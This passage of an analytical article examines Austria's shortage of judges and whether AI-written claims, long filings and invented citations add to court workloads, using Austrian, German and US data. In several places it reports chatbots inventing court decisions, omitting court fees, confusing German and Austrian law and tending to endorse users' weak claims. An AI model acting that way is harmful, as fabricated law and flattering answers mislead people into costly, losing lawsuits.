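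Merging the 16 courts would save about €3 million a year, the cost of 21 posts. On these figures, that is more than the whole review of tasks would achieve. The merger would also let the presidents of the higher regional courts assign judges where there is more work. It would do little to reduce the overall workload, since the district courts as a whole are at 120% even with the quiet ones included.

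Wotschke supported the plan, saying the network of courts dates from 1848, when a farmer had to be able to walk to court and back in a day. The FPÖ moved that parliament reject all closures. Stefan argued that people in the countryside would find it harder to get to a court and that some of the 16 courts hold proceedings in minority languages. Sporrer cannot merge courts alone, because that requires a regulation by the whole government.

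### From the protest to the call for a summit

On 16 October, the last day of the protest, the Greens put a parliamentary question to Sporrer about her plans for the overloaded justice system, as Heute's *Justiz am Limit* (2026) reports. Austrian ministers have two months to answer such questions, so she has until about mid-December.

The associations heard little new in the following weeks. Summer described the political reaction as very restrained. She said the government referred to AI, the 17 measures and moving staff around, without explaining who would move where. She ruled out moving judges from one kind of court to another because all of them were overloaded.

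Sporrer was a little more specific on 11 November, when she said in a late television news interview that the budget made no provision for new posts but that she would provide "very clear" additional staff by converting existing ones. News.at's *Sporrer verspricht mehr Personal für Staatsanwälte* (2026) reports that she was also asked about her own future. Markus Marterbauer, the finance minister, was replacing Andreas Babler as vice-chancellor, which put the minister responsible for the budget at the head of her party's side of the government. Sporrer insisted that she would remain justice minister.

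On 26 November the general assembly of the judges' association and the leadership of the union section passed a joint resolution, published a few days later, asking Chancellor Christian Stocker of the ÖVP to call a summit with Sporrer, Marterbauer and Alexander Pröll, the state secretary responsible for the public service. According to News.at's *Richter und Staatsanwälte fordern Justizgipfel* (2026), they wanted a binding agreement on the stages in which the government would close the gap and on how it would pay for them. Sporrer already agrees that the courts need new posts, but the other three have more say over whether she gets them.

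In the same resolution, the associations wrote that the review of tasks and the use of AI would by no means be enough to relieve the courts noticeably. They reserved the right to take further measures if no relief was in sight by the end of January.

The number of missing posts had also grown, from roughly 320 in October to almost 400, though Heute's *Personalnot in der Justiz* (2026) gives 380. The resolution describes the situation as having become dramatically worse, but new cases cannot explain an increase of 60 in six weeks. Between January and October, the shortage at the district and regional courts had grown only from 225 to 250.

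More likely, the associations were now counting more courts. The October figure left out the Federal Administrative Court, and Kanduth's 40 or more posts for that court bring the total to 360. The remaining 20 could come from rounding, since "more than 250" and "40 or more" are both minimums, or from a post or two at other courts. The new number can't include the roughly 200 court officers that the *Justizgewerkschaft* considers missing, because the total would then be well over 500.

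### 41 posts at the expense of other staff

On 4 December, four days after the call for a summit, the judges' association and the union section responded to Sporrer's announcement of 41 additional posts for judges and prosecutors. The breakdown in Richtervereinigung's *Zusätzliche Planstellen sind ein erster Schritt* (2026) includes the Federal Administrative Court, which supports the idea that the larger figure for the shortage also includes that court.

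| | Missing posts, according to the associations | Posts announced |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and criminal courts | more than 250 | 25 |
| Prosecutors' offices | about 70 | 10 |
| Federal Administrative Court | 40 or more | 6 |

The civil and criminal courts would get 25 new posts, a quarter of the 100 that Kanduth wanted as a first step. These would lower judges' average workload by about two percentage points. The workload rose by roughly three points in 2025, so the new posts would offset about seven months of growth.

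The associations called the announcement a first step and a sign that the government had heard them, but they object that the posts come from support staff. Heute's *41 neue Justiz-Posten* (2026) contains the phrase "Verschiebung von Lücken" (a shifting of gaps) and reports that judges' and prosecutors' representatives warn of longer proceedings.

Sporrer herself has made much of the argument for this objection. In July she told parliament that keeping the case managers and legal assistants would relieve judges and prosecutors. If she now turns such jobs into judges' posts, the new judges will spend part of their time on work that lower-paid staff used to do. The exchange would still help if the ministry gave up posts it no longer needs, for instance because electronic files have made some office work unnecessary. It would help much less if the posts came from understaffed offices, and the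 *Justizgewerkschaft* had warned in September that the support staff were no better off than the judges.

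## The case for people who go to court with AI

Some AI-written filings must come from people with a real claim that they could not have put on paper before, though Kanduth and Wukovits spoke of the filings only as extra work. If a landlord keeps a tenant's €1,500 deposit, a lawyer may cost more than the deposit. Other people don't know that they have a claim, or can't write a formal letter in German. An AI model can explain the claim and draft it in minutes, for little or no money. Even Pfarrhofer, who complained about the quality of AI-written filings, counted this as a benefit.

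If the tenant is right, the hearing about the deposit is extra work for a judge, but courts exist to do that work. This is compatible with the associations' demands, since more justified claims would also require more judges.

People without a lawyer also often face an opponent who has one. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems, found that 44.4% of the disputes were between a private individual and a company or institution. Companies and institutions usually have someone to write their letters.

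### When people can act without a lawyer

Austrians could represent themselves in many cases long before AI. At a district court, the Code of Civil Procedure generally requires a lawyer only for claims above €5,000, and people can act for themselves in many family and tenancy matters whatever the amount. They can write the claim at home or dictate it at the court on an office day. At a regional court, ordinary civil cases require a lawyer, but labour and social insurance cases require one only on appeal.

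| | Lawyer required at first? | Court fee | Does the loser pay the other side's lawyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil claim up to €5,000 | no | rises with the claim | yes |
| Civil claim above €5,000 | usually | rises with the claim | yes |
| Labour case | no | none up to €2,500, then as above | usually |
| Social insurance case, such as a disability pension | no | none | not normally, if the insured person loses |
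| Criminal report | no | none | does not apply |

Claimants pay a court fee when they file, based on the amount they demand, not the amount the court awards. In the early 2020s the fee was about €800 for a claim of €10,000 and about €3,000 for a claim of €100,000, and it has gone up since. Claimants who win get the fee back from the other side. Lawyers typically charge a few hundred euros an hour or use a statutory tariff that rises with the amount in dispute. The loser has to reimburse the winner's legal fees at the tariff rate.

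Legal aid (*Verfahrenshilfe*) is for people who can't pay for a case without cutting into what they need to live on. The court grants it only if the case is not obviously hopeless, so someone who applies before suing gets a judge's first opinion on the claim without paying the court fee. Legal aid can cover court fees, experts, interpreters and, if necessary, a lawyer, but not the other side's lawyer. The court can demand the money back within three years if the person's finances improve.

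People who earn too much for legal aid but too little to hire a lawyer for a modest claim probably have the most to gain from AI. Employees need it less because the Chamber of Labour (*Arbeiterkammer*), a statutory body to which most of them belong, advises its members for free and often represents them in court.

### Do people get better results with AI?

The research comes from the United States, and the most favourable result concerns complaints to companies, not court cases. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, by Shin, Kim and Shin, analysed 1,134,512 complaints that consumers sent to the federal financial watchdog between 2015 and 2024. It estimated that using AI raised the chance of a favourable outcome by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

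People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups' averages could mislead. Shin and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether people use AI but should not otherwise affect the company's answer. If that assumption holds, their estimate is more convincing than a simple comparison.

A company can settle a complaint because the letter is clear and refusing would be a nuisance, but a judge has to decide whether the law supports the claim. Two studies of the US federal courts found much less benefit from AI there.

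*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) compares how cases with an unrepresented party ended before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Recent cases that have already finished are mostly quick ones, which could distort the comparison, so the study includes only cases that ended within 180 days and were filed early enough to have had the full 180 days.

| How the case ended | Before | After |
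|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that outcomes are broadly unchanged. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that people without a lawyer now lose less often and settle more often, and that this deserves more attention. The objection is only partly right. Dismissals rose as losses fell, so the combined share of losses and dismissals fell only from 79% to 76%, and a settlement can be for a small sum.

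The absolute numbers support the case for AI better. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, because far more people were suing. If AI brought many of them to court, it helped some get money they would not otherwise have had, even though the average claim did no better. The study can't show how many people sued because of AI, since everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, leaving no comparison group without it.

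*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a US lawsuit, from unrepresented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a second large group of cases under federal statutes. It flagged a complaint as AI if its score passed a threshold. The score combined three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and words that AI models use unusually often.

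Among freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. A gap of that size in about a sixth of cases would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one percentage point, which is consistent with the small change Shah and Levy found. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged ones (6.4%) and 28 of the 333 others (8.4%), too few to tell whether the rates differ.

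The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4. Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons why they still did worse. AI models are good at producing legal-sounding prose but less good at setting out the facts of a particular case. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker claims. And the models' answers tend to support the user's view, so a person with a poor claim may become convinced that it is a good one.

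The score also works best on text copied straight from a chatbot. Someone who uses AI to understand the law and then writes the complaint in their own words is probably in the comparison group. The higher dismissal rate may therefore reflect pasting in AI text more than using AI at all.

Reddit users are much more positive. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, favourable accounts outnumber unfavourable ones by about 20 to 1 among posts that describe a clear result. But people who won are more likely to write about it, and nobody checked the stories. Comparing different kinds of dispute is more informative. Users reported success in 50.0% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 25.8% of those where the opponent had one. AI seems to help least against opponents with lawyers, who are the hardest to face alone, though those opponents may simply have had stronger cases.

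### Who the new claimants are

AI would do more for access to justice if it reached people who had never been to court. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of the AI-flagged complaints came from people whose names had not appeared in it before, compared with 70.2% of the other complaints. This suggests that habitual litigants don't write most of the AI filings, although some of these people may have sued outside the sample.

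The evidence on money and education is mixed. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found that, within highly urbanised areas, AI-written consumer complaints were somewhat more common where people had less education (21.4% against 17.8%). In the federal courts, however, the share of unrepresented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, granted to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it.

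Georgetown Law argues that economic hardship drives people to court without a lawyer and that they turn to AI because they can afford nothing else. The falling share of fee waivers doesn't refute this, because Cohen-Sasson also found that unrepresented plaintiffs filed 54.7% more cases per quarter than before. If the fee-waiver shares apply to all of these cases, the number of plaintiffs poor enough to get a waiver still rose by about 30%, and the number without one rose by about 70%. The figures don't show how many of the plaintiffs without a waiver were short of money.

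The American results don't carry over directly to Austria, mainly because losing costs less in the United States. The federal filing fee is $405 however much the plaintiff demands, and each side usually pays its own lawyer. An Austrian who demands €100,000 and loses owes several thousand euros in court fees and must also pay the other side's lawyer, so the same rate of failure would do more harm there. The outcome data also end in 2025, so most of the complaints came from weaker AI models than people use now.

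### The Salzburg claim and its fees

A man in Salzburg filed a largely AI-written claim with the labour and social court. It read like a law firm's work and demanded a large sum. He found out only after filing that court fees of several thousand euros were due immediately, which the chatbot had not mentioned. *KI-Klage in Salzburg* (Januschewsky, 2026) retells the case from a report in the newspaper Salzburger Nachrichten, whose source was Sofia Wörgetter, a civil judge.

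Fees of that size suggest that he demanded roughly €70,000 or more. Januschewsky, who works with AI every day and writes about it, thinks that a model asked for a convincing claim tends to put in a high figure because it sounds strong. A lawyer might have advised him to sue for part of the money first, which lowers the fee. The Chamber of Labour could have explained the costs to him for free. He would have got the fee back if he had won, but the retelling doesn't include the outcome.

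Employees who ask AI for advice also risk getting an answer based on the wrong country's law. The Local's *Why AI can give you the wrong advice about your employment rights* (2026) reports that advisers at the Chamber of Labour in Lower Austria increasingly see people who have asked ChatGPT or Gemini first. The chamber says the tools often mix up German and Austrian employment law, for instance on dismissals. This is probably because far more German-language text is about Germany than about Austria.

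The same confusion could mislead people about costs. German labour courts don't ask for a fee in advance, and at first instance each side pays its own lawyer, whoever wins. An Austrian who relies on an answer based on German law would therefore underestimate both court fees and lawyers' fees. Nobody has reported that this happened to the man in Salzburg. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Klagen vor Arbeitsgerichten* reports that AI is leading some claimants into a cost trap even in Germany.

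People can also lose money before they get to court. Januschewsky mentions a hotel employee who had AI write a letter ending the job with immediate effect. The Chamber of Labour in Salzburg put the loss at €4,000. Kronen Zeitung's *Die KI weiß nicht immer, was wirklich Recht ist* (2026) reports that two of the chamber's experts in Burgenland explained in September 2026 why AI is often a poor adviser on legal questions. The chamber's advisers mostly meet people whose problems are still unsolved, so they hear little from those AI helped.

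Januschewsky advises people to ask the model what fees and risks a claim involves. Asking would probably have been enough to warn the man in Salzburg, but the advice only helps people who already suspect that suing costs money. AI companies could do more by having their models warn about the costs whenever someone asks them to write a claim. The courts could put the same warning on their forms.

### Is the fault in AI or in unchecked use?

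Austrian lawyers who have written about AI mostly don't want people to stop using it. In an editorial for the lawyers' journal *Österreichisches Anwaltsblatt* (2025), Bettina Knötzl, vice-president of the Vienna bar, hoped that her colleagues would use its opportunities for the good of people seeking justice. After the Supreme Court refused to consider the substance of an appeal full of invented decisions, Hanschitz (2026) concluded in *Austrian Supreme Court Gives AI-generated Appeal Short Shrift* that "AI is not the problem – uncritical reliance on AI is".

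Knötzl and Hanschitz belong to the same Viennese law firm, so their agreement doesn't show what the whole profession thinks. Lawyers also benefit from a rule that someone qualified should check what AI writes. But people outside the profession, including Januschewsky, have reached the same view, and the American dismissal rates are at least compatible with it.

The distinction works well for lawyers. They know how to check a draft, and the Supreme Court pointed out that they can face disciplinary proceedings even for careless mistakes. A person without a lawyer faces no such proceedings and can check much less. Anyone can use the government's free online legal database to check whether a decision exists, but judging whether it supports the claim takes legal knowledge that this person lacks.

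Parties have a right to be heard, which means that the court must take note of their arguments before it decides, and a judge can't tell whether a filing has been checked without reading it. Januschewsky says this shifts costs to the state, because AI makes writing almost free while checking costs as much as before. If users checked their filings, judges would not have to search for decisions that don't exist, but they would still have just as much text to read.

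## Whether AI is making filings longer and more numerous

A long filing used to take far more time to write than to read, but AI has reversed this. A lawyer who writes ten pages a day needs 40 working days, or about 320 hours, to write 400 pages. Someone who reads a page in two to three minutes needs 13 to 20 hours to read them. A model that produces 50 words a second can write 400 pages of 300 words each in 40 minutes, but they take just as long to read.

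Although nobody planned it, the work of writing also filtered out weak arguments, because each one took an evening to write or added to a lawyer's bill. Now people have little reason to drop anything, and the judge and the opponent spend their time on whatever stays in.

For a judge, 13 to 20 hours is a third to a half of a 40-hour week, and more than a quarter of the 48-hour week that a workload of 120% implies. If a party appeals, the appeal judges have to read the filing too.

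The opponent may be worse off. A lawyer who charges €300 an hour would bill €4,000 to €6,000 for reading 400 pages. In a dispute over a €1,500 deposit, the landlord would do better to pay, even if the claim is wrong. A landlord who won would not recover much of the lawyer's bill either, because the tariff does not depend on the number of pages.

A judge can skim 400 pages in a little over three hours at 30 seconds a page, but Januschewsky points out that the judge doesn't know beforehand which 20 of 200 pages matter or which citations are invented.

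AI can add to the reading in several ways at once, and they multiply:

- reading time = cases × filings per case × pages per filing × time per page

If there were 10% more cases, 10% more filings in each case and 10% more pages in each filing, judges would have 33% more to read. False citations add checking time. The ministry's staffing calculation includes only the extra cases. The evidence is strongest for extra cases and weakest for longer filings, which Kanduth warned about.

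### Long filings in Austria

The most detailed Austrian examples come from two Salzburg judges who spoke to the Salzburger Nachrichten. In Januschewsky's retelling, Claudia Klampfer described 200-page claims that would have fitted on five to ten pages. She also mentioned a 7,000-page *Urkundenerklärung*, a party's statement on the documents in evidence. Sofia Wörgetter, who told the newspaper about the man with the unexpected court fees, described a hearing where it emerged that none of the high court decisions the plaintiff cited existed.

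The 7,000 pages are a weaker example of AI making filings longer, because stacks of that size usually consist largely of copied contracts, emails and bank statements, which people could produce long before AI. They were still a real problem for the judge. Even at ten seconds a page, they would take 19 hours to get through. Reading them at two to three minutes a page would take six to nine working weeks, though nobody reads a stack of documents that way.

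A 200-page claim with ten pages of substance looks much more like a chatbot's work. How much such claims matter depends on how often they arrive. If each of the 1,478 judges at the district and regional courts received one a month, the 190 unnecessary pages in each would take every judge 76 to 114 hours a year, or about 4% to 7% of a 1,700-hour working year. Nationwide, that would equal the full-time work of 66 to 99 judges. At one such claim per judge per year, it would equal the work of six to eight. Klampfer's account doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

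Lawyers in Germany report similar things. In a news agency report carried by the Bayerische Staatszeitung in September 2026, Munich lawyer Holger Weimann said that courts were already getting filings of hundreds of pages in simple civil cases. His remark, which included no supporting figures, accompanied a call by lawyers in the conservative CSU party for AI tools in the courts.

On the first day of the Austrian protest, the litigation funder Jufina joined the warnings. Its *Aktionswoche für den Rechtsstaat* (2026) quotes its chief, Stefan Schleicher, on a flood of AI-generated claims "of doubtful quality". Jufina pays for other people's lawsuits and takes an agreed share of the money if they win, so slow courts delay its income. People who can sue cheaply with a chatbot may also have less need of a funder. Schleicher gave no figures and said that the problem *could* now grow, while praising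 how quickly the courts still worked, so his statement adds little to what the judges said.

The Salzburg protest, like those elsewhere, was mainly about staffing. In *So geht es nicht mehr*, Lovric (2026) reports a demand for 20 more posts.

### More cases at the German social courts

Germany has better numbers. Its social courts decide disputes about pensions, health insurance and welfare benefits. People who claim benefits pay no court fee there and don't need a lawyer, so writing the claim was one of the few obstacles to filing. They can also file an urgent application asking the court to order a provisional payment, for instance to cover rent while the main case continues.

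In *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (August 2026), Rath interviewed the president of the Federal Social Court, Germany's highest court for social law. She warned that a massive AI-driven increase in urgent cases could block the courts, and spoke of AI-written filings "that lead to nothing".

Official figures confirm the increase. New cases in Hesse had fallen for years before they began rising in 2025, and they kept rising in the first quarter of 2026 (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026). Sächsische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit* reports the first rise in a long time in Saxony, mainly in welfare and unemployment cases. Berlin's social court is an exception because its caseload had already been growing for some time (Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg, 2026). The figure for urgent cases in North Rhine-Westphalia,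 Germany's most populous state, comes from a press release by an association of judges and prosecutors, Neue Richter*innenvereinigung's *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026).

| Social courts | Cases counted | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia | urgent cases only | +55% |
| Hesse | all new cases | almost +20% |
| Berlin | claims and urgent cases | +16% |
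| Detmold, one court in North Rhine-Westphalia | all new cases | +11% |
| Saxony | claims and urgent cases | +8% |

The association attributes part of the increase to AI and calls chatbots a potentially useful aid for people in such disputes. The president of the social court in Duisburg (Sozialgericht Duisburg) writes in its *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) that there is much to suggest AI was largely responsible for the jump in urgent cases, especially in the second half of 2025.

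Sozialgericht Detmold received 641 more cases than the year before, and 506 of them were about basic income support for jobseekers, a field that grew by 55%. Disability cases grew by only 5%, and disputes over benefits for asylum seekers fell slightly. Legal aid decisions rose by just 12, to 871. Since these claimants pay no court fees, legal aid mainly pays for a lawyer, so most of the additional claimants probably came without one, although some legal aid decisions will have followed later. One would expect this pattern if AI had written their applications.

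A shortage of lawyers could also explain this. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) describes a decline in the number of lawyers who specialise in social law, partly because the fees are low. According to a parliamentary question printed by the Bundestag, there are 1,619 of them, compared with 11,314 specialists in employment law, and the shortage is a main reason why people turn to AI. But the decline has been going on for a long time, so although it can explain why people use a chatbot instead of a lawyer, it doesn't easily explain why urgent cases jumped within a few months.

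A change in how job centres decide on benefits could cause a sudden jump in cases, and the court totals don't rule that out. A benefit reform that took effect on 1 July 2026 came too late to explain the 2025 figures, but the court in Gelsenkirchen expected it to bring in more cases, so the 2026 figures will be harder to interpret.

The increase also started from a low level. New cases at the social courts fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to federal statistics cited by VdK (2026), a large German welfare association. This earlier decline may help explain why Duisburg coped well. Its backlog grew by only 4.4% in 2025, and the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. If that average includes urgent cases, which end quickly, an increase in urgent cases would lower it even if no other cases got faster.

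The Saxon courts' annual figures partly show whether the new applications "lead to nothing". When judges there decided urgent cases by court order in 2025, applicants won at least in part in 24.4% of them. According to Sächsische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit, the rate was 26.1% in 2024 and 27.1% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with an unusually high 37.3% in 2022. Most urgent applications failed before AI too, and the share that fails has grown only slightly. But judges had to decide more of them, settling 58% of urgent cases by order, up from 49% a year earlier. The rest ended in other ways, for example because the applicant gave up.

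Stuttgarter Nachrichten reports that the labour courts in Baden-Württemberg are also receiving more claims and taking longer to handle them. A wave of redundancies would have the same effect, so this is weaker evidence about AI than the figures from the social courts.

### More Americans suing without a lawyer

The two large American studies cover a longer period than the German figures, and both also examine the text of the filings. Shah and Levy counted an average of 23,210 federal civil cases a year with an unrepresented party from fiscal year 2005 to 2022. The number then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. These cases had made up about 11% of federal civil cases for two decades, but their share rose to 16.8% by 2025.

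Cohen-Sasson, who counted only plaintiffs, found nearly the same rise in their share, from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% after it. The share had barely moved before ChatGPT came out. It then climbed by about three percentage points a year, with no clear jump at the release, as one would expect if people gradually learned what the tool could do. It reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the data.

The courts' total caseload grew far less. Cohen-Sasson found that the average number of new cases per quarter rose by only 2.9%, because cases with a lawyer became slightly rarer. Shah and Levy put the total for 2025 about 14% above its earlier average. At least in the first years, the change was mostly in who was suing. This still adds work for judges, who have to give more guidance to people without a lawyer and read their filings more charitably.

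Several details point to AI. Shah and Levy divided cases into simple and complex ones by how many people went without a lawyer before 2022. The share of unrepresented cases rose sharply among the simple ones, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and hardly at all among the complex ones, such as patents. In all but six states, the number of unrepresented cases was higher in 2025 than in any year before AI, which makes a local cause unlikely. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* also treats the concentration in simple cases as a sign of AI, but acknowledges that the cause is hard to determine.

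Georgetown Law objects that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the share of unrepresented plaintiffs was already above the long-run average in the last four quarters before ChatGPT, at 13.1%. But it was 19.6% in the last four quarters of the data, so most of the increase came later.

Georgetown Law blames economic hardship instead, since people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. If so, the number of unrepresented defendants should have risen, but Shah and Levy found that it fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. The number of cases with an unrepresented plaintiff almost doubled, to 39,167. Hardship can also make people sue, for instance to stop a foreclosure, so these figures weaken the explanation but don't rule it out.

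It is harder to dismiss Georgetown Law's argument that people had to go to court themselves after the US government cut back its enforcement of consumer protection and civil rights law in 2025, the year of the largest increase. Those are among the fields where unrepresented cases grew most, and neither study separates the effect of the cuts from that of AI.

### How much of the text comes from AI

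To test for AI directly, Shah and Levy drew 200 random complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023. The share it flagged rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026.

Georgetown Law calls such detectors unreliable. They can mistake the English of non-native speakers for AI, and the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not include legal texts. However, Pangram produced only one false alarm on the 800 older complaints. This is weaker evidence for complaints by people without a lawyer, since the archive contains relatively few of them. Georgetown Law also notes that detectors miss a lot of AI text once someone has paraphrased it, which would make the true share higher than 18%.

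Cohen-Sasson's writing-style score gives a similar result. It also flags some complaints from before ChatGPT, so he subtracts that earlier rate. That leaves 13.9% of freely written complaints and 4.3% of those on court forms, which have less room for AI prose. The quarterly rate rose along with the number of ChatGPT users, but this is fairly weak support because the same is true of almost anything that grew between 2023 and 2025.

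These shares limit how much of the increase AI drafting can explain. Unrepresented plaintiffs filed 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 after it, so about 35% of the later cases are additional. If AI wrote 13.9% of the complaints and none of those plaintiffs would have sued without it, AI drafting would account for about 40% of the increase. When court forms are included, the AI share is 9.8%, which would account for just over a quarter of the increase.

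The visible AI text accounts for far less than the whole rise, though the comparison is rough because the text sample covers only two groups of cases. AI may also have caused more of the increase without leaving a trace in the text. For example, someone can ask a chatbot whether they have a claim, learn that they do, and fill in the form themselves.

### More filings in each case

A person with a chatbot can also answer every letter from the other side and file one motion after another. American courts list each filing, order and hearing date in a case as a docket entry. Shah and Levy counted the entries from the first 180 days of each case in 54 of the 94 federal district courts.

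| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | Before AI | Second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an unrepresented party | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| of these, simple cases | 16.4 | 24.3 |
| of these, complex cases | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Cases with lawyers only | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Each unrepresented case produced 38% more docket entries, and there were also more cases, so total entries per court rose by 158%. The number of cases per court must therefore have grown by about 87% (2.58 divided by 1.38 is 1.87), which contributed more to the increase than the longer dockets did.

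Cases with lawyers on both sides also had 23% more entries. Lawyers use AI too, and Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which each side writes more because the other does. This fits Kanduth's remark that lawyers, too, send in long filings. The growth in entries per case only began in 2025, so there is little data on it. Entry counts also don't measure length, since an entry can be a one-line scheduling order or a 60-page motion.

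Some AI-written cases also end early. Cohen-Sasson found that, among complaints whose cases had ended, 47.8% of those flagged as AI-written ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. The court has to read these complaints once and make a decision, but the defendant may not have to do anything. Shah and Levy found no change in how many unrepresented cases end within 180 days. American courts have more work, but so far they have not become slower.

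### Decisions that don't exist

Invented court decisions are the easiest effect to attribute to AI, because people seldom made up plausible case references before. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, of which 1,264, more than half, came in the first ten months of 2026. Some of this growth comes from better detection, as courts have become more alert to the problem.

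Heute's *Falsche Beweise! KI sorgt für Chaos vor Gericht* (2026) reports that invented laws and false judgments have turned up in dozens of cases in England. It also mentions manipulated victim statements.

According to *Commit or Abstain?*, the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Specialised legal research tools do better than general chatbots but still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of queries in one evaluation.

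The 2,203 matters are few compared with the 41,490 unrepresented cases that American federal courts received in a single year. Judges probably spend more time checking citations that turn out to be real than dealing with invented ones. Once a judge has come across one invented decision, they need to check every citation in similar filings. At the median rates Cohen-Sasson found, an AI-flagged complaint of 5,000 words has 30 legal citations, compared with 20 in one from before ChatGPT. At three minutes each, checking all 30 takes an hour and a half. Checking whether a real decision supports the argument takes longer, and AI models also cite real decisions that don't.

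### Other reasons why files grow

Long filings have causes unrelated to AI. Klaus Fürlinger of the governing ÖVP said in the budget debate on 8 July that filings that used to be five pages long are now 25 because lawyers argue everything three times (Fürlinger, 2026). He said they fear that an appeal court will otherwise fault them for leaving something out. He added that trials that once took half a day now take three, and that three or four experts may work on a single point of detail.

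Fürlinger also described a file that reached 1,000 pages before the first hearing. Buyers had sued a property developer over building defects. The developer then formally notified all the contractors of the dispute, which allows them to join the case, and their filings went into the file too. Fürlinger proposed reconsidering the rules on who may join and did not blame AI.

His account, like Kanduth's, is weak because it comes from one person who gave no count. He also didn't say when filings were still five pages long. If he was thinking of the 1990s, most of the growth came before AI, but if he meant five years ago, AI may have contributed. The two explanations also work together, because a lawyer who is afraid of leaving something out has always had a reason to write 25 pages, and AI makes them easier to write.

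Litigation funding has also increased the number of cases by lowering the cost of going to court. Jufina, which warns of AI claims, makes its money from lawsuits. It helps people recover excessive rents, loan processing fees and online casino losses, and many of them would not have sued at their own risk.

The timing in Austria suggests that AI is not the main cause of the shortage. The district courts' workload rose by almost seven percentage points in 2023, more than in any other year since 2020. In 2023, only about 1% of American complaints contained detectable AI text. Austrians may have taken up chatbots faster than Americans, but hardly by enough to explain the increase. The workload percentages don't account for the length of filings, so if longer filings are common, the courts need even more judges than the ministry calculates.

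In 2025 the rise at the district courts sped up again, from 3.3 to 4.6 points, while the rise at the regional courts stayed at 1.9. This would fit more claims by people without a lawyer, who mostly go to the district courts. But the courts got 27 new posts in 2024, which held down the workload that year, so the difference may have nothing to do with AI.

### Where AI would show up in Austria

The German and American increases came mainly in cases that cost little to start and don't require a lawyer. In Austria's ordinary courts, the closest match is social insurance cases, where a claimant risks little money. A surge like Germany's should appear there well before it does in civil claims for large sums.

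Even so, much of the increase would not reach the ordinary courts. The fastest growth at the court in Detmold was in basic income support. In Austria, disputes over unemployment benefits go to the Federal Administrative Court, and disputes over social assistance go to the administrative courts of the nine provinces. The associations' count of missing posts includes the Federal Administrative Court but not the provincial courts.

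The flood of criminal reports that Wukovits described is also plausible, perhaps more so than a flood of 400-page civil claims, because criminal reports are free to file. The German and American figures don't cover criminal reports, so they can't confirm or refute what she said.

AI is probably already adding some work to Austrian courts, and increasingly so. Judges in Salzburg have seen the long claims and the invented decisions, and countries with better figures show more cases from people without a lawyer. This evidence is not enough to estimate the size of the effect in Austria. It would be wrong to apply the 55% from North Rhine-Westphalia or the 158% from the United States, since losing a case costs much less there.

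The Justice Ministry could find out without much effort. Software can count the pages in the courts' electronic files by year, type of case and whether the party had a lawyer. Running an AI detector on a random sample of 200 claims from each year since 2019, as in Shah and Levy's study, would show how much of the text AI wrote, provided the detector had first been tested on older Austrian filings. The ministry could then measure how long judges spend on a claim written with AI, which it needs to know for its staffing calculation anyway.

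## What a court may refuse to read

A judge can't refuse to read a 400-page claim just because it is too long. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which has constitutional rank in Austria, gives everyone the right to a fair hearing within a reasonable time. The European Court of Human Rights takes this to mean that courts must properly examine the parties' arguments and evidence, a duty at the core of the right to be heard.

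In Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands (1994), the Strasbourg court held that the right to a fair hearing requires judges to give reasons for a decision but not to answer every argument in detail. In Kraska v. Switzerland (1993), a Swiss federal judge had complained at a public deliberation of not having been able to study the whole file. The court found no violation, because nothing suggested that the judges had failed to examine the appeal with care. An Austrian judge can therefore decide a 400-page claim in a short judgment, but someone still has to look at every page to know which arguments need no answer.

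Article 6 also protects the opponent and everyone whose case is waiting. A filing that takes up a third of a judge's week delays other people's hearings. The European Court of Human Rights therefore accepts formal requirements for filings that serve a legitimate purpose and are proportionate. Parliament could probably set a page limit with sensible exceptions, but a judge can't make one up for a single claim because it is inconvenient.

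### The risk of reversal

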